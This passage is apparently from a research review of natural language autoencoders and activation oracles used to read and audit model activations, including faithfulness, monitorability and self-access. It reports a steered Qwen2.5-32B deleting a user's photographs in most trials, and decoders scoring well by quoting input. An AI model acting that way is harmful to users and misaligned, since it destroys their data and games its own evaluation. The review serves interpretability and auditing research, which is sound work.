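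*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a different check, in which a reconstructor from another NLA, never trained with the decoder, reconstructed activations from the decoder's descriptions. For the released Qwen NLA, this outside reconstructor did no worse than the decoder's own. For the Gemma NLA, the decoder's own reconstructor did better in some tests, which suggests that training had produced some conventions specific to that pair.

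The decoder can also score well by copying. It can't reproduce the whole input, because the training texts are longer than a description, but it can quote the end. In Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA, descriptions share a run of 2.8 tokens with the input on average. In a version that received the activations of 12 consecutive tokens, the average was 11.2. A reconstructor given those last 12 tokens and no description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for that NLA. The decoder can therefore get most of a good score by quoting a short passage that an auditor can already read in the input.

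### What the warm-start summaries build in

Claude writes the summaries for the warm start from the text alone, without access to the activation. The prompt asks it for the features a language model would use to predict the next words, and for what the model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this prompt is deliberately leading and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. To limit the problem, they used mostly ordinary text, which has no assistant whose motives Claude might guess at. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs under topic headings, persists to the end of training. So even though an NLA's user asks no question, the prompt given to Claude still shapes every description.

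Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, also tested how much of the summaries' content survives reinforcement learning. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the summaries. When every summary ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", the decoder learned to add it, and reinforcement learning removed it completely in under 100 of 780 steps. Praise of Carthage woven into the summaries nearly vanished too. Descriptions have a limited length, so words that are the same for every activation take up space without helping the reconstructor.

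False summaries had a more worrying effect. Zhang and Turner had Claude write untrue statements related to each text. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal one, while nearly all its claims remained false. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even in its false summaries, and Zhang and Turner suggest that this may be enough. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each summary, which was about the last token, reached 0.67. They also suggest that the false claims may vary with the text in a regular way, so that the reconstructor can learn what each kind of falsehood indicates.

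These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents, but they suggest that the biases to worry about are those that vary with the activation. Training removes a bias that is the same everywhere, but reconstruction training doesn't push against one that varies. If Claude tended to write that the target model suspects a test whenever a text looked artificial, that phrase would help to reconstruct activations from artificial texts, so it could survive training whether or not the target model suspected anything.

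Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, arrived at the idea independently of Anthropic, but used a different warm start and got different descriptions. Chalnev first trained LoRA decoders and reconstructors on Qwen3-8B to answer LatentQA questions and predict neighbouring tokens, then trained them by reconstruction. The descriptions mostly read as guesses about the surrounding text. For example, when the text has Alice giving apples to Bob, the decoder describes Sarah giving away marbles.

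About 95.7% of the descriptions were specific enough to pick out their own activation from 1,000 others, but Chalnev notes that this mainly confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works. The average cosine similarity between original and copy was about 0.8. For unit vectors the squared error is $2(1 - \cos\theta)$, here about 0.4, so the FVE was at most about 0.6. In multiplication problems with two-digit answers, the decoder never gave the right answer, although a linear probe could read the first digit from the same activations every time. Chalnev expects training by reconstruction to reinforce whatever the decoder does at the start, whether that is describing the activation or guessing the text.

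### What more reconstruction training adds

In Anthropic's own tests, descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose, though sometimes only modestly. The NLA for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on questions about the input text. Bazzani and Mossing tracked a wider range of abilities in Qwen3-8B over 500 steps, and the FVE rose throughout. All of these abilities improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the decoder kept getting better at naming secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected, but got worse at mentioning how the target might have solved a maths problem and at indicating when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the descriptions dropped these details because other information, including quotations, raised the score more.

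The objective has another weakness. Lek and colleagues show that for vectors of length one, the lowest expected error that any reconstructor can reach given a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert_2,$$

where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all activations that might have led to $z$. Suppose four activations are equally likely, pointing up, down, left and right. A description that says "horizontal" rules out two of them, but left and right average to zero, as do all four together. The best possible error is 2 either way, so the decoder earns nothing for a true and useful statement. Lek and colleagues instead have the second model remove noise from a blurred copy of the activation with the help of the description, a task in which "horizontal" does help. On three models, their descriptions stayed about as useful as those of a standard NLA, with a smaller growth in unsupported claims.

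Bazzani and Mossing keep the squared error but give the decoder activations from 28 layers and a learned summary of earlier positions. In a short final phase of training, they add a reward from a language model that checks the decoder's claims against the text and its likely continuations. The resulting decoder beat the standard NLA on most of their tests. This reward gives up part of the advantage of training by reconstruction, however, because the decoder again learns from a judge that is given the text but not the activation. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague.

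Bauer and colleagues had hoped that NLA training would improve the label-free part of an activation oracle's training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already tried something close to this, taking the decoder for Opus 4.6 at four stages of NLA training and fine-tuning each version on Pan and colleagues' questions. All four made better oracles than Opus 4.6 fine-tuned on the questions alone, but more reinforcement learning did not reliably help, and the warm-start version sometimes did best. They also tried a much simpler preparation, training the model to reproduce the 1 to 50 tokens before an activation. This was often just as good and took less compute, although after two or three million examples the model sometimes ignored the question and recited the preceding text. They conclude that an NLA is not currently the most practical starting point for an oracle.

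## Does freezing the decoder cost accuracy?

In the only direct comparison so far, freezing the decoder reduced accuracy very little. Pepper and colleagues trained decoders in the style of activation oracles, with LoRA matrices of rank 4, on the same labelled vectors they used to train their mappings, and scored both kinds of decoder the same way.

| Decoder for Llama-3.1-8B | Recall@1 on new topics | Hit rate on new SAE features |
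|---|---|---|
| Untrained injection | 0.04% | 36.4% |
| Frozen decoder with trained mapping | 82.9% | 59.2% |
| Rank-4 LoRA decoder | 81.6% | 62.3% |

Each score for the two trained decoders has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.85$ if the errors are independent. The frozen decoder's 1.3-point lead on topics could be due to chance, but the LoRA decoder's 3.1-point lead on features is probably real. Pepper and colleagues call the performance comparable, which seems fair. On features, the frozen decoder gains 22.8 points over untrained injection, which is 88% of the LoRA decoder's 25.9-point gain.

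However, the two frozen results come from different mappings. The topic result uses the full-rank mapping, which has 16.8 million trained parameters, and the feature result uses $\alpha h + b$, which has 4,097. A LoRA of rank $r$ adds $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ parameters to each weight matrix. Activation oracles usually place one on every matrix in the model's layers, which takes about 10.5 million parameters for Llama-3.1-8B at rank 4. The frozen decoder therefore had more trained parameters than the LoRA decoder on topics, but on features the LoRA decoder had about 2,500 times as many and scored three points higher.

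The number of trained values doesn't fully explain those three points. Extra capacity inside the decoder made the descriptions slightly better, but when Pepper and colleagues added a low-rank term to the mapping in front of the decoder, the hit rate for the same features fell from 59.2% to 55.2%.

The small training set may also favour the mapping with few trained parameters. Pepper and colleagues trained $\alpha h + b$ on different fractions of the features and found diminishing returns beyond 20,000 to 30,000 labelled vectors. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles, which have far more trained parameters and a different task, were still improving between 400,000 and a million examples.

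### What a single question leaves untested

Every example in this comparison uses the same question, what "X" means, and has a short label as its answer. This suits a frozen decoder, because the mapping transforms the activation without access to the question. The decoder receives the same $f(h)$ whether someone asks about the user's gender or the model's next step, and its original weights have to pick out the relevant part. LoRA changes the layers where the question and the vector interact, so training can make the decoder process the same vector differently for different questions. A comparison with only one question can't measure this advantage.

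A frozen decoder might still handle varied questions well. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got different information from a decoder with no additional training just by changing the prompt, and the map $\alpha h + b$ preserves every difference between activations. Pepper and colleagues call training on diverse questions an obvious extension of their method and suggest adding the context-prediction task from activation oracles, but they have not tried either.

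The LoRA decoders in the comparison are also much more limited than a full activation oracle. They trained only on feature labels and topic descriptions, without the mixture of tasks that made Karvonen and colleagues' oracles more general. Their rank was 4, whereas the oracles in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* have rank 64 in every linear layer. Pepper and colleagues did not fine-tune all the weights of any decoder, and they did not test frozen or LoRA decoders on an audit of a model with a secret. They also left LoRA out of their two-hop questions, their only test on ordinary activations. The result therefore shows that a frozen decoder is about as good as these LoRA decoders at naming clean vectors, but not how well it would answer an auditor's questions.

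### Training a mapping and a decoder together

*Universal Activation Verbalizer*, released in May 2026, trains both the decoder and a mapping into it. The mapping lets one decoder read several target models, whose vectors differ in length and format. For the same reason, Meng and colleagues use an affine mapping, which they fit without labels. They run the same text through both models and choose $W$ and $b$ so that $Wx + b$ predicts the second model's activation at each token from the first model's activation $x$.

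The mapping in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* expands one activation into eight vectors, then uses attention with 64 learned queries to turn these into 64 input vectors for the decoder. It has about 241 million trained parameters, nearly 60,000 times as many as $\alpha h + b$ in Llama-3.1-8B, so the argument that a small mapping can't store associations doesn't apply to it.

In the first stage of training, the decoder is frozen and the mapping is trained so that the decoder reproduces a short text from a single activation. In the second, the mapping is trained together with rank-64 LoRA matrices in the decoder, on about 951,000 questions and answers. The test has 1,500 questions about texts that the decoder isn't given: 700 ask for facts, 593 ask about things like topic or sentiment (the researchers call these classification), and 207 ask for a summary. The scores below are BERTScores,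 which measure how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

| Method | Target Qwen3-4B | Target Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping and LoRA, decoder from the target model | 0.344 | 0.379 |
| Mapping and LoRA, Qwen3-4B as decoder | (same as above) | 0.369 |
| LatentQA: LoRA, no learned mapping | 0.327 | 0.370 |
| Activation oracle: LoRA, no learned mapping | 0.234 | 0.362 |
| Patchscopes, untrained | −0.190 | −0.147 |
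| SelfIE, untrained | −0.199 | −0.136 |

Using a decoder from another model family reduces accuracy only slightly here. For Llama-3.1-8B the score drops by 0.010, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero, and for Gemma-3-4B the researchers found no clear difference. With Qwen3-4B as the shared decoder, scores ranged from 0.354 for Gemma-3-4B to 0.377 for Yi-1.5-34B, a model more than eight times the decoder's size. A small decoder also takes less compute to train. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the second training stage took 11.6 GPU-hours per pass over the data with the 4B decoder, compared with 26.5 when Gemma decoded its own activations.

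The comparison with LatentQA is more relevant to freezing. LatentQA has no learned mapping but scores almost as well as the combined method. On Qwen3-4B, the combined method scored 0.017 higher (95% confidence interval 0.007 to 0.026) and gave the better answer on only 53% of questions. Even this small gain may not come from the mapping, because the two methods had different training schedules. The choice of recipe can make a larger difference. On the same model, the activation oracle scored 0.093 below LatentQA, although both use LoRA of the same rank.

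Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found only a slight gain from a learned affine map in informal tests, though they "weakly recommend" one for future work. Part of that gain may come from scaling the injected activation better. Their decoder is sensitive to this scale, which they fixed before reinforcement learning and did not adjust afterwards, whereas an affine map can learn its own.

A mapping therefore makes a very large difference to a frozen decoder and a small one to a decoder that has been fine-tuned. A likely reason is that the two kinds of training can partly do the same job. Suppose a mapping replaces $h$ with $Wh$, and a matrix $K$ in the decoder's first layer then computes $KWh$. Leaving out normalisation, LoRA can produce the same result from the original vector if

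$$(K + BA)\,h = KWh, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad BA = K(W - I).$$

The product $BA$ has rank at most $r$, so LoRA can copy the mapping's effect on $K$ exactly only when $K(W - I)$ also has rank at most $r$. Even then the match is imperfect, because the update also affects how $K$ processes ordinary tokens, and the residual stream still carries $h$ instead of $Wh$. A fine-tuned decoder can probably still learn much of what a mapping would do, but no mapping can change how the later layers combine the vector with a question.

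### Which part supplies the content

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* also reports an experiment that removes one part of the system at a time. The decoder with its trained LoRA matrices, but without the mapping's output, did much better than the original decoder on classification but remained weak on facts and summaries. Only the full system did well on those two tasks. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning the decoder mainly improves how it handles the task, while the mapping supplies the specific content.

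This conclusion needs care, because the mapping is the activation's only route into the decoder in this system, so removing the mapping's output also removes the activation. The decoder with LoRA alone can learn what an answer about a film review usually looks like, but it has no information about which country "this place" is in. The ablation shows that the content comes from the activation, but not that a *learned* mapping is necessary. LatentQA's scores suggest that it isn't, including on factual questions, where LatentQA reached 0.349 on Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.374 for the full system and 0.158 for the activation oracle.

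In another condition, closer to the frozen approach, the researchers used the first-stage mapping with the original, unchanged decoder. The answers were only modestly better than those of the decoder alone. But this mapping had been trained to make the decoder repeat a text after one fixed prompt, and had never been trained on questions. A frozen decoder with a mapping trained on all 951,000 questions and answers would have been the informative test, but the researchers didn't include it. The later *Faithful Activation Verbalization* has no frozen stage either, since it trains the mapping and the decoder together from the start.

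Reusing the LoRA matrices gives better evidence that they and the mapping learn different things. The researchers trained the full system on one target model, then kept the decoder and its LoRA matrices fixed and trained only a new mapping for a second target. With LoRA matrices trained on Llama's activations, the score on Qwen3-4B's activations was 0.347, compared with 0.344 when both parts were trained on Qwen3-4B's. With LoRA matrices trained on Qwen3-4B's activations, the score on Llama's was 0.346, compared with 0.369 when both parts were trained on Llama's. Most of what the LoRA matrices learned was therefore useful for either target, as one would expect if they had mostly learned how to answer questions.

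A frozen decoder gets its answer format from the mapping's bias. When Pepper and colleagues switched to capitalised labels, the descriptions' accuracy barely fell, from 61.8% with ordinary labels to 60.7%. The bias is a single constant vector, which is enough to set one format, but an auditor needs many kinds of answer. The system in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* scored 0.143 on facts when it was trained only on classification and summaries. Further training on facts alone raised this to 0.366 but lowered the score on the original tasks from 0.314 to 0.195. Training on all the tasks together gave 0.361 on facts and 0.314 on the original tasks. The mapping and the LoRA matrices both changed during this training, so we can't tell which of them had to change for the system to answer the new kind of question.

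All of these systems are still inaccurate. GPT-4.1-mini compared 50 of the combined system's factual answers with the source texts and rated 70% at least partly correct about the topic, but only 24% at least partly correct about the details.

### Asking a model about an injected pain state

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, November 2026) might look like strong evidence for fine-tuning. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in several open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states, and that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. Ferrara gave Qwen2.5-32B a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80% of trials with the pain direction added and never without it.

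Ferrara then tested whether models can report this state. Ferrara added the direction to a model's activations while it read a neutral task and wrote its answer, then asked it in a new turn what had changed. The model had five options: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, and nothing. Because the altered answer might reveal the state, each trial had a control in which the model received the same transcript without the added direction.

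The untrained models almost never named pain. Ferrara tested three versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three wordings and four strengths. In 35 of these 36 combinations, the models never answered "pain". In the other, they did so in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the transcript alone. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of the 2,880 trials in which Ferrara had added a direction. Keeping the pain direction active while the model answered raised the rate to at most 1.9% at about the strength used in the original work. Yet a linear probe on the activation just before the answer distinguished pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy.

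Ferrara's trained adapter, by contrast, named the state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. Pepper and colleagues use "adapter" for their input mapping, but Ferrara's is a rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices of the model that gives the report. Because it changes that model's weights and includes no input mapping, it belongs with the fine-tuned decoders. Ferrara trained it on 80 tasks, with the transcript's text held constant across states so that only the activations could reveal the answer.

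The perfect score was for new tasks involving states seen in training. Ferrara also trained adapters on six directions and tested them on five others. With the question worded as in training, the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B named none of the new states correctly, and the one for Qwen2.5-7B was right in 0% to 6% of trials. The Qwen adapter always labelled sadness as pain, the closest direction it had trained on. The adapters look more like classifiers with a fixed set of labels than general readers of activations. Ferrara warns that the training may have created the ability to report the state rather than revealed an existing one.

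The study compares an untrained model with a fine-tuned one, but not with a frozen model that has a trained mapping. When Ferrara added the pain direction directly at the token where the unmodified model gives its answer, the model named pain in at most 5 of 60 trials. But Pepper and colleagues' decoder also failed on topic vectors until it had a trained mapping. The probe shows that the relevant information is available in a simple form, and $\alpha h + b$ would pass it on, but whether a frozen decoder could then put it into words is untested. Changing a model's weights doesn't seem to be enough by itself either. Tagliabue and colleagues had released adapters that train away a model's habit of denying that it has feelings, and models with these adapters still didn't name pain beyond isolated small excesses.

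### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use the same target model and training data for every decoder and vary only which part is trained. The data should be the activation oracle's mixture of tasks, since using only feature labels would repeat the existing comparison. The main conditions for Llama-3.1-8B could be the following.

| Decoder | Trained numbers |
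|---|---|
| Frozen, with $\alpha h + b$ | 4,097 |
| Frozen, with a full-rank mapping | 16.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 6 | 15.7 million |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 168 million |
| All weights fine-tuned | about 8 billion |

The full-rank mapping and the rank-6 LoRA have nearly the same number of trained values, so comparing them would show whether training inside the decoder matters. Each fine-tuned decoder should also run with a learned mapping, to measure what the combination adds. All of these setups need the same activations, injection layer and injection rule, because the large gap between LatentQA and the activation oracle on Qwen3-4B shows that such choices may matter a lot. Each setup also needs its own learning-rate search.

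Every decoder should go through the same audits, on versions of the target model that it never trained on and with secrets that don't appear in the text. Running each decoder without any activation, and again with an activation from the wrong text, would help to interpret the scores. The first control would show how well a decoder can score by guessing without an activation, which did well on classification in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

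*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* switches off LoRA in a chosen range of layers by setting the $B$ matrices there to zero. The same technique could show where fine-tuning matters. If an oracle still passed its audits with LoRA active only in the first few layers, its training would mostly be adapting the input, and a better mapping might achieve the same. If it failed without LoRA in the later layers, a frozen decoder would probably have trouble matching it.

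Training four decoders at three learning rates each would take a manageable total of roughly 120 GPU-hours, assuming 10 GPU-hours per run, as for Karvonen and colleagues' Qwen3-8B oracle. Full fine-tuning and the combined versions would add to that. Freezing saves little time per step, because the error still has to pass back through every layer to reach the mapping.

The audits are the harder part. The Taboo test has only 20 secret words. If each word counts as one independent trial, a success rate of 21% has a standard error of

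$$\sqrt{\frac{0.21 \times 0.79}{20}} \approx 9 \text{ points},$$

which would hide a difference as small as the three points between LoRA and the frozen decoder on SAE features. Reducing the error to 2 points would take more than 400 words, each with its own fine-tuned target model. Testing every decoder on the same words would reduce that number somewhat, but the existing audits could still only reveal a large cost of freezing.

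## Does a model read its own activations better than another model does?

Pepper and colleagues freeze the decoder as a precaution, which makes sense only if a model reads its own activations better than another model would and changing its weights could reduce that advantage. The first condition is unproven, but Belinda Li and colleagues tested it in November 2025 as their privileged access hypothesis. Their main experiment supports it, by a wide margin for some kinds of vector. It is less clear where the advantage comes from and whether freezing would protect it.

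### Several decoders for one target

The target is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned five models to describe its SAE features, using the same public labels and injecting each feature's vector at the embedding layer. Llama-3.1-8B itself, the older Llama-3-8B and the chat version Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct received the vector directly. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B received it through a randomly initialized linear projection that was trained along with the decoder.

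To grade a description, another language model, the simulator, predicts from the description alone how strongly each token in a passage matches the vector. Given "city names", it might predict 0.9 for "NYC" and 0.1 for "visit". The *simulator score* is the correlation between these predictions $\hat a_t$ and the true values, averaged over passages $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h_t(x), v\rangle,\ \hat a_t(x)\big)\Big].$$

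Because this works for any vector $v$, the researchers could also test the decoders on full activations from web text and on differences between two activations, although the training data contained only features. The table gives scores multiplied by 100, with all standard errors below one point.

| Decoder | New SAE features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
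| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LoRA, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Label of the nearest training feature in the same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

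On full activations, Llama-3.1-8B scores more than twice as high as Qwen3-8B and about four times as high as the 70B model with a random projection. Being the same or nearly the same model as the target matters more here than having nine times as many parameters.

But the size of the lead depends heavily on the kind of vector. On new SAE features, which resemble the training data, Llama-3.1-8B leads Qwen by only 4.5 points. On full activations it leads by 28.6, and Qwen does much worse than an untrained copy of the target or a simple lookup of the nearest label. A likely reason is that Qwen's projection has only handled feature vectors and fails on anything else, while Llama has no projection. The widest gaps in the table may therefore reflect the projection more than Qwen's ability to interpret what it receives.

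### Scarce labels and patched activations

Llama's advantage over Qwen is largest when labels are scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, which is 0.8% of the full set, Llama reaches 71% of its final score and Qwen 35% of its own. These scores come from a judge model that compares each description with the existing label. The other percentages Li and colleagues report imply that Llama scores roughly 54 and Qwen 25 at this stage, and 76 and 70 after training on all the data. Llama's lead shrinks from almost 30 points to about 6, so Qwen seems to be learning something that Llama has from the start. The head start is still useful because labelling features takes a lot of compute.

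A second task uses *activation patching*, in which researchers replace an activation during one run of the target with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, they might run the target on "Paris is the capital of" and insert an activation from its run on "Rome is the capital of". The decoder receives the original sentence and the inserted activation, and predicts whether the target's answer changes and what it becomes. The table shows how often the decoder got both parts right.

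| Target | Decoder from the target | Same decoder, trained without the activation | Decoder from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

Each model is the better predictor of its own results, as the hypothesis requires. But a decoder from the target that never receives the inserted activation still beats the other model, which does. To see what this implies, let $S$ be the score of the target's own decoder and $O$ the score of the other model, with subscript 1 when the activation is present and 0 when it is absent. The lead then splits into two parts:

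$$S_1 - O_1 = (S_0 - O_0) + \big[(S_1 - S_0) - (O_1 - O_0)\big].$$

The part in square brackets is the advantage from using the activation better. Li and colleagues don't report $O_0$, but as long as the activation doesn't make the other model worse, the bracket is at most $S_1 - S_0$, which is 4.1 of the 9.9 points for Qwen and 3.4 of the 6.9 points for Llama. The rest presumably comes from being better at predicting what the target would say. A model with Llama's weights will tend to complete a sentence about Paris the way Llama does, whether or not it receives an activation. The target's own weights do have an advantage, but at least half of it doesn't come from reading activations.

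### What the comparison shows about freezing

Every trained self-explainer in these experiments is a fine-tuned decoder, so fine-tuning does not erase a model's advantage in reading its own activations. The method of fine-tuning also seems to matter little. LoRA scored higher than full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, on each kind of vector, but by no more than two points. If any change to the original weights did serious damage, full fine-tuning should have scored much lower.

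The chat version of the target gives the strongest hint that drift hurts performance. Its weights moved during chat training, before it was trained to describe features, and it finishes 2 to 3 points behind the target on all three kinds of vector. However, before training on labels, the chat version scores 43.5 on full activations and the base model 43.3, so the deficit appears only after that training. Llama-3-8B, which also has different weights, shows almost no deficit. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the target, the chat version scored 57.1 with the judge model and the target 43.5. They attribute this to abilities that chat training adds, which would have far outweighed any harm from drift.

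A decoder and its target can also differ because the target has changed and the decoder has not. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which a decoder trained on one model reads activations from three fine-tuned copies of that model, each of which conceals a different word. On identical text, the decoder names the concealed word of the copy it is reading 12% to 25% of the time, and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. So a decoder can pick up something specific to its target even though their weights differ. The fine-tuning was narrow, however, and a larger change could be harder to handle.

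Decoders that start as copies of the target model usually outperform other decoders. In their survey, Barez and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning "elicits and refines a latent capability". This would support Pepper and colleagues' belief that a model has a special ability to read its own activations, but weaken their case for keeping the decoder frozen.

Nobody appears to have compared how well a model and another model read the first model's activations while varying how far training moves the decoder's weights. One could train a decoder from each model, penalizing movement away from its starting weights, and repeat this at several penalty strengths. If training erodes a model's privileged access to its own activations, its lead over the other model should shrink as the penalty weakens. Without such an experiment, the argument for freezing the decoder rests on a deficit of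 a few points in one chat model, and results from Gemma contradict it.

### A shared coordinate system

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, suggest that a model has an advantage in reading its own activations because it already works in its own representational space, whereas another model has to learn how the two spaces correspond. On this account, the advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection. Belinda Li makes a similar point in favour of self-explanation, noting that an outside explainer has to learn an alignment that the model itself doesn't need.

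A small example shows what this reading predicts. Suppose two models hold exactly the same information about every text, but the second model's vectors are rotated versions of the first's:

$$h_B = Q\,h_A.$$

If $Q$ is a quarter turn in two dimensions, then $(1, 0)$ in model A corresponds to $(0, 1)$ in model B. The two vectors have a dot product of zero, and B would misread A's vector if given it directly. After multiplication by $Q$, B would read the vector as well as A does. On this account, a model's advantage in reading its own activations should disappear once the other model has a good enough projection.

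Li and colleagues used the 70B model to test whether shared coordinates explain the target's advantage in reading its own activations. They first trained the 70B model's projection without labels, by running the same text through both models and minimising the distance between the 70B model's activation and the projected activation of the target. Compared with starting from a random projection, this closed 93% of the gap to the target's own LoRA decoder on SAE features, 56% on full activations and 39% on activation differences. Shared coordinates seem to explain most of the advantage on features and about half of it on full activations.

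The remaining gap could come from a real difference in ability or from a poor projection. The paper's formula matches each layer of the target to the layer with the same number in the larger model. Layer 16 is halfway through the 8B model but only a fifth of the way through the 70B model, which has 80 layers. Matching layers by relative depth might have worked better. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains a more flexible mapping together with the decoder, and its Qwen decoder reads Llama's activations almost as well as Llama's own decoder does.

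Li and colleagues also measured how similar each model's activations are to the target's, and found that models with more similar activations generally give better descriptions. The average dot-product similarity is 97% for Llama-3-8B, 85% for the chat version and 0.1% for Qwen. This fits the coordinate reading well. A rotation alone could reduce the similarity to zero, so the figure for Qwen doesn't mean that Qwen represents different things.

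The coordinate reading also helps explain why Pepper and colleagues need only a small mapping. The function $\alpha h + b$ can stretch and shift a vector but can't rotate it, so it should work only when the decoder already shares the target's coordinates. Nobody seems to have tested this by training a full-rank mapping from Llama's topic vectors into a frozen Qwen model and comparing the result with a frozen Llama. If both models named the topics equally well, using the same model as the decoder would reduce the training data needed but wouldn't give deeper access to the activations.

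### One decoder for several models

Kim, Mun and Han's *One Adapter Pair per Model* (August 2026) takes the idea of shared coordinates much further, building a common 3,072-dimensional space for the middle-layer activations of four small models from different developers. Each model has its own linear encoder $E$ into this space and linear decoder $D$ out of it. The mapping also uses fixed normalisation and two small networks that all the models share. Training uses the same text run through every model. The losses reward each model's encoder and decoder for preserving that model's activations, predicting the other models' activations on the same text, and placing matching texts close together.

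The researchers then froze the common space and attached new models by training only their encoders and decoders, without labels. For one of these models, OLMo-2-7B, training on 10,000 text positions was enough to match its representation of a text to another model's representation of the same text more than 99% of the time.

Another model they attached was Qwen2.5-7B, for which a natural language autoencoder was already available. They left the NLA unchanged and had it describe activations from the other models after translating them into Qwen2.5-7B's space:

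$$\text{description} = \mathrm{NLA}\big(D_{\text{Qwen2.5}}(E_{\text{source}}(h))\big).$$

The test of the descriptions used nine kinds of text, such as mathematics, toxic comments and requests that a model might refuse. A simple classifier was trained to identify the kind of text from descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own activations, then applied to descriptions of the other activations. Guessing would get 11% right. The last column compares the NLA's reconstruction with Qwen2.5-7B's actual activation on the same text.

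| Model that produced the activation | Kind of text identified | Cosine similarity of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.3% | 0.866 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 94.4% | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.1% | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% | 0.820 |
| Falcon3-3B | 88.2% | 0.820 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 84.9% | 0.848 |

With an activation from the wrong text, the cosine similarity is only about 0.33. OLMo's lower accuracy comes almost entirely from one kind of text, film reviews labelled by sentiment, where the classifier identified only 6%. By this test, therefore, a decoder that never trained on these other models can describe their activations nearly as well as those of the model it was built for. Coming from the same family doesn't seem to help, since Qwen3-4B does no better than SmolLM2.

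The test is coarse, though, because a description only has to convey the general kind of text. In the paper's medical example, the NLA describes a piece on cancer prevention when the activation comes from Qwen2.5-7B, on ageing and cancer when it comes from Llama, and on prostate imaging when it comes from SmolLM2.

Many pairs of models also lack a good linear match. Before building the common space, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama-3.2-3B and checked whether it could match a text to its counterpart among 4,096. Four candidates succeeded at least 98% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B succeeded less than 5% of the time, and the researchers excluded them. These models may need a more flexible mapping, since *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports good results for Gemma-3-4B and a larger Yi model. But the simplest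 version of the coordinate reading, in which models differ only by a linear change of basis, fails for more than half of the candidates they list.

Even a good translation may not give equal access, because the training rewards a translated Llama activation for matching what Qwen2.5-7B would have computed on the same text. The cosine similarity in the table measures the same match. With a perfect score, the NLA would be describing Qwen2.5-7B's activation, with anything peculiar to Llama removed. The pre-trained projection of Li and colleagues has the same objective. Such a mapping can easily preserve content that both models share, but an auditor usually cares most about content that is in the target and not in other models, such as a secret or a false belief.

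In another experiment, Kim and colleagues inserted a translated activation from one model into the upper layers of another and let the second model predict the next token. The predictions matched those of the receiving model in 72% to 88% of cases. When they inserted Llama's translated activation into Qwen's upper layers, a sentence about the speaker's identity continued with "I am Qwen". They replaced only the activation at the last position, so the receiving model still had its own processing of the earlier text. Still, the result suggests that translation mainly carries information about the text and that the receiving model supplies the rest.

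A model's activations do contain some information that other models' activations lack. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compares probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct, using either its own activations or those of other models. On factual questions where the models disagree, probes on the model's own activations do better from roughly the first third of the network onwards, but they have no advantage in mathematics. Decoders should therefore be tested separately on content that models share and on content that only the target has. If the target's advantage as a decoder is only that it already uses the right coordinates, another model with a good projection should match it on shared content. The other model could still do worse on target-specific content if its projection discards what the two models don't have in common.

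### Predicting behaviour without activations

The simple form of the hypothesis fails on the third task in Belinda Li and colleagues' paper. The target answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicts whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what. Both models are chat models, and the scores count only predictions that get both parts right.

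| Target | Llama as explainer | Qwen as explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 62.7% |

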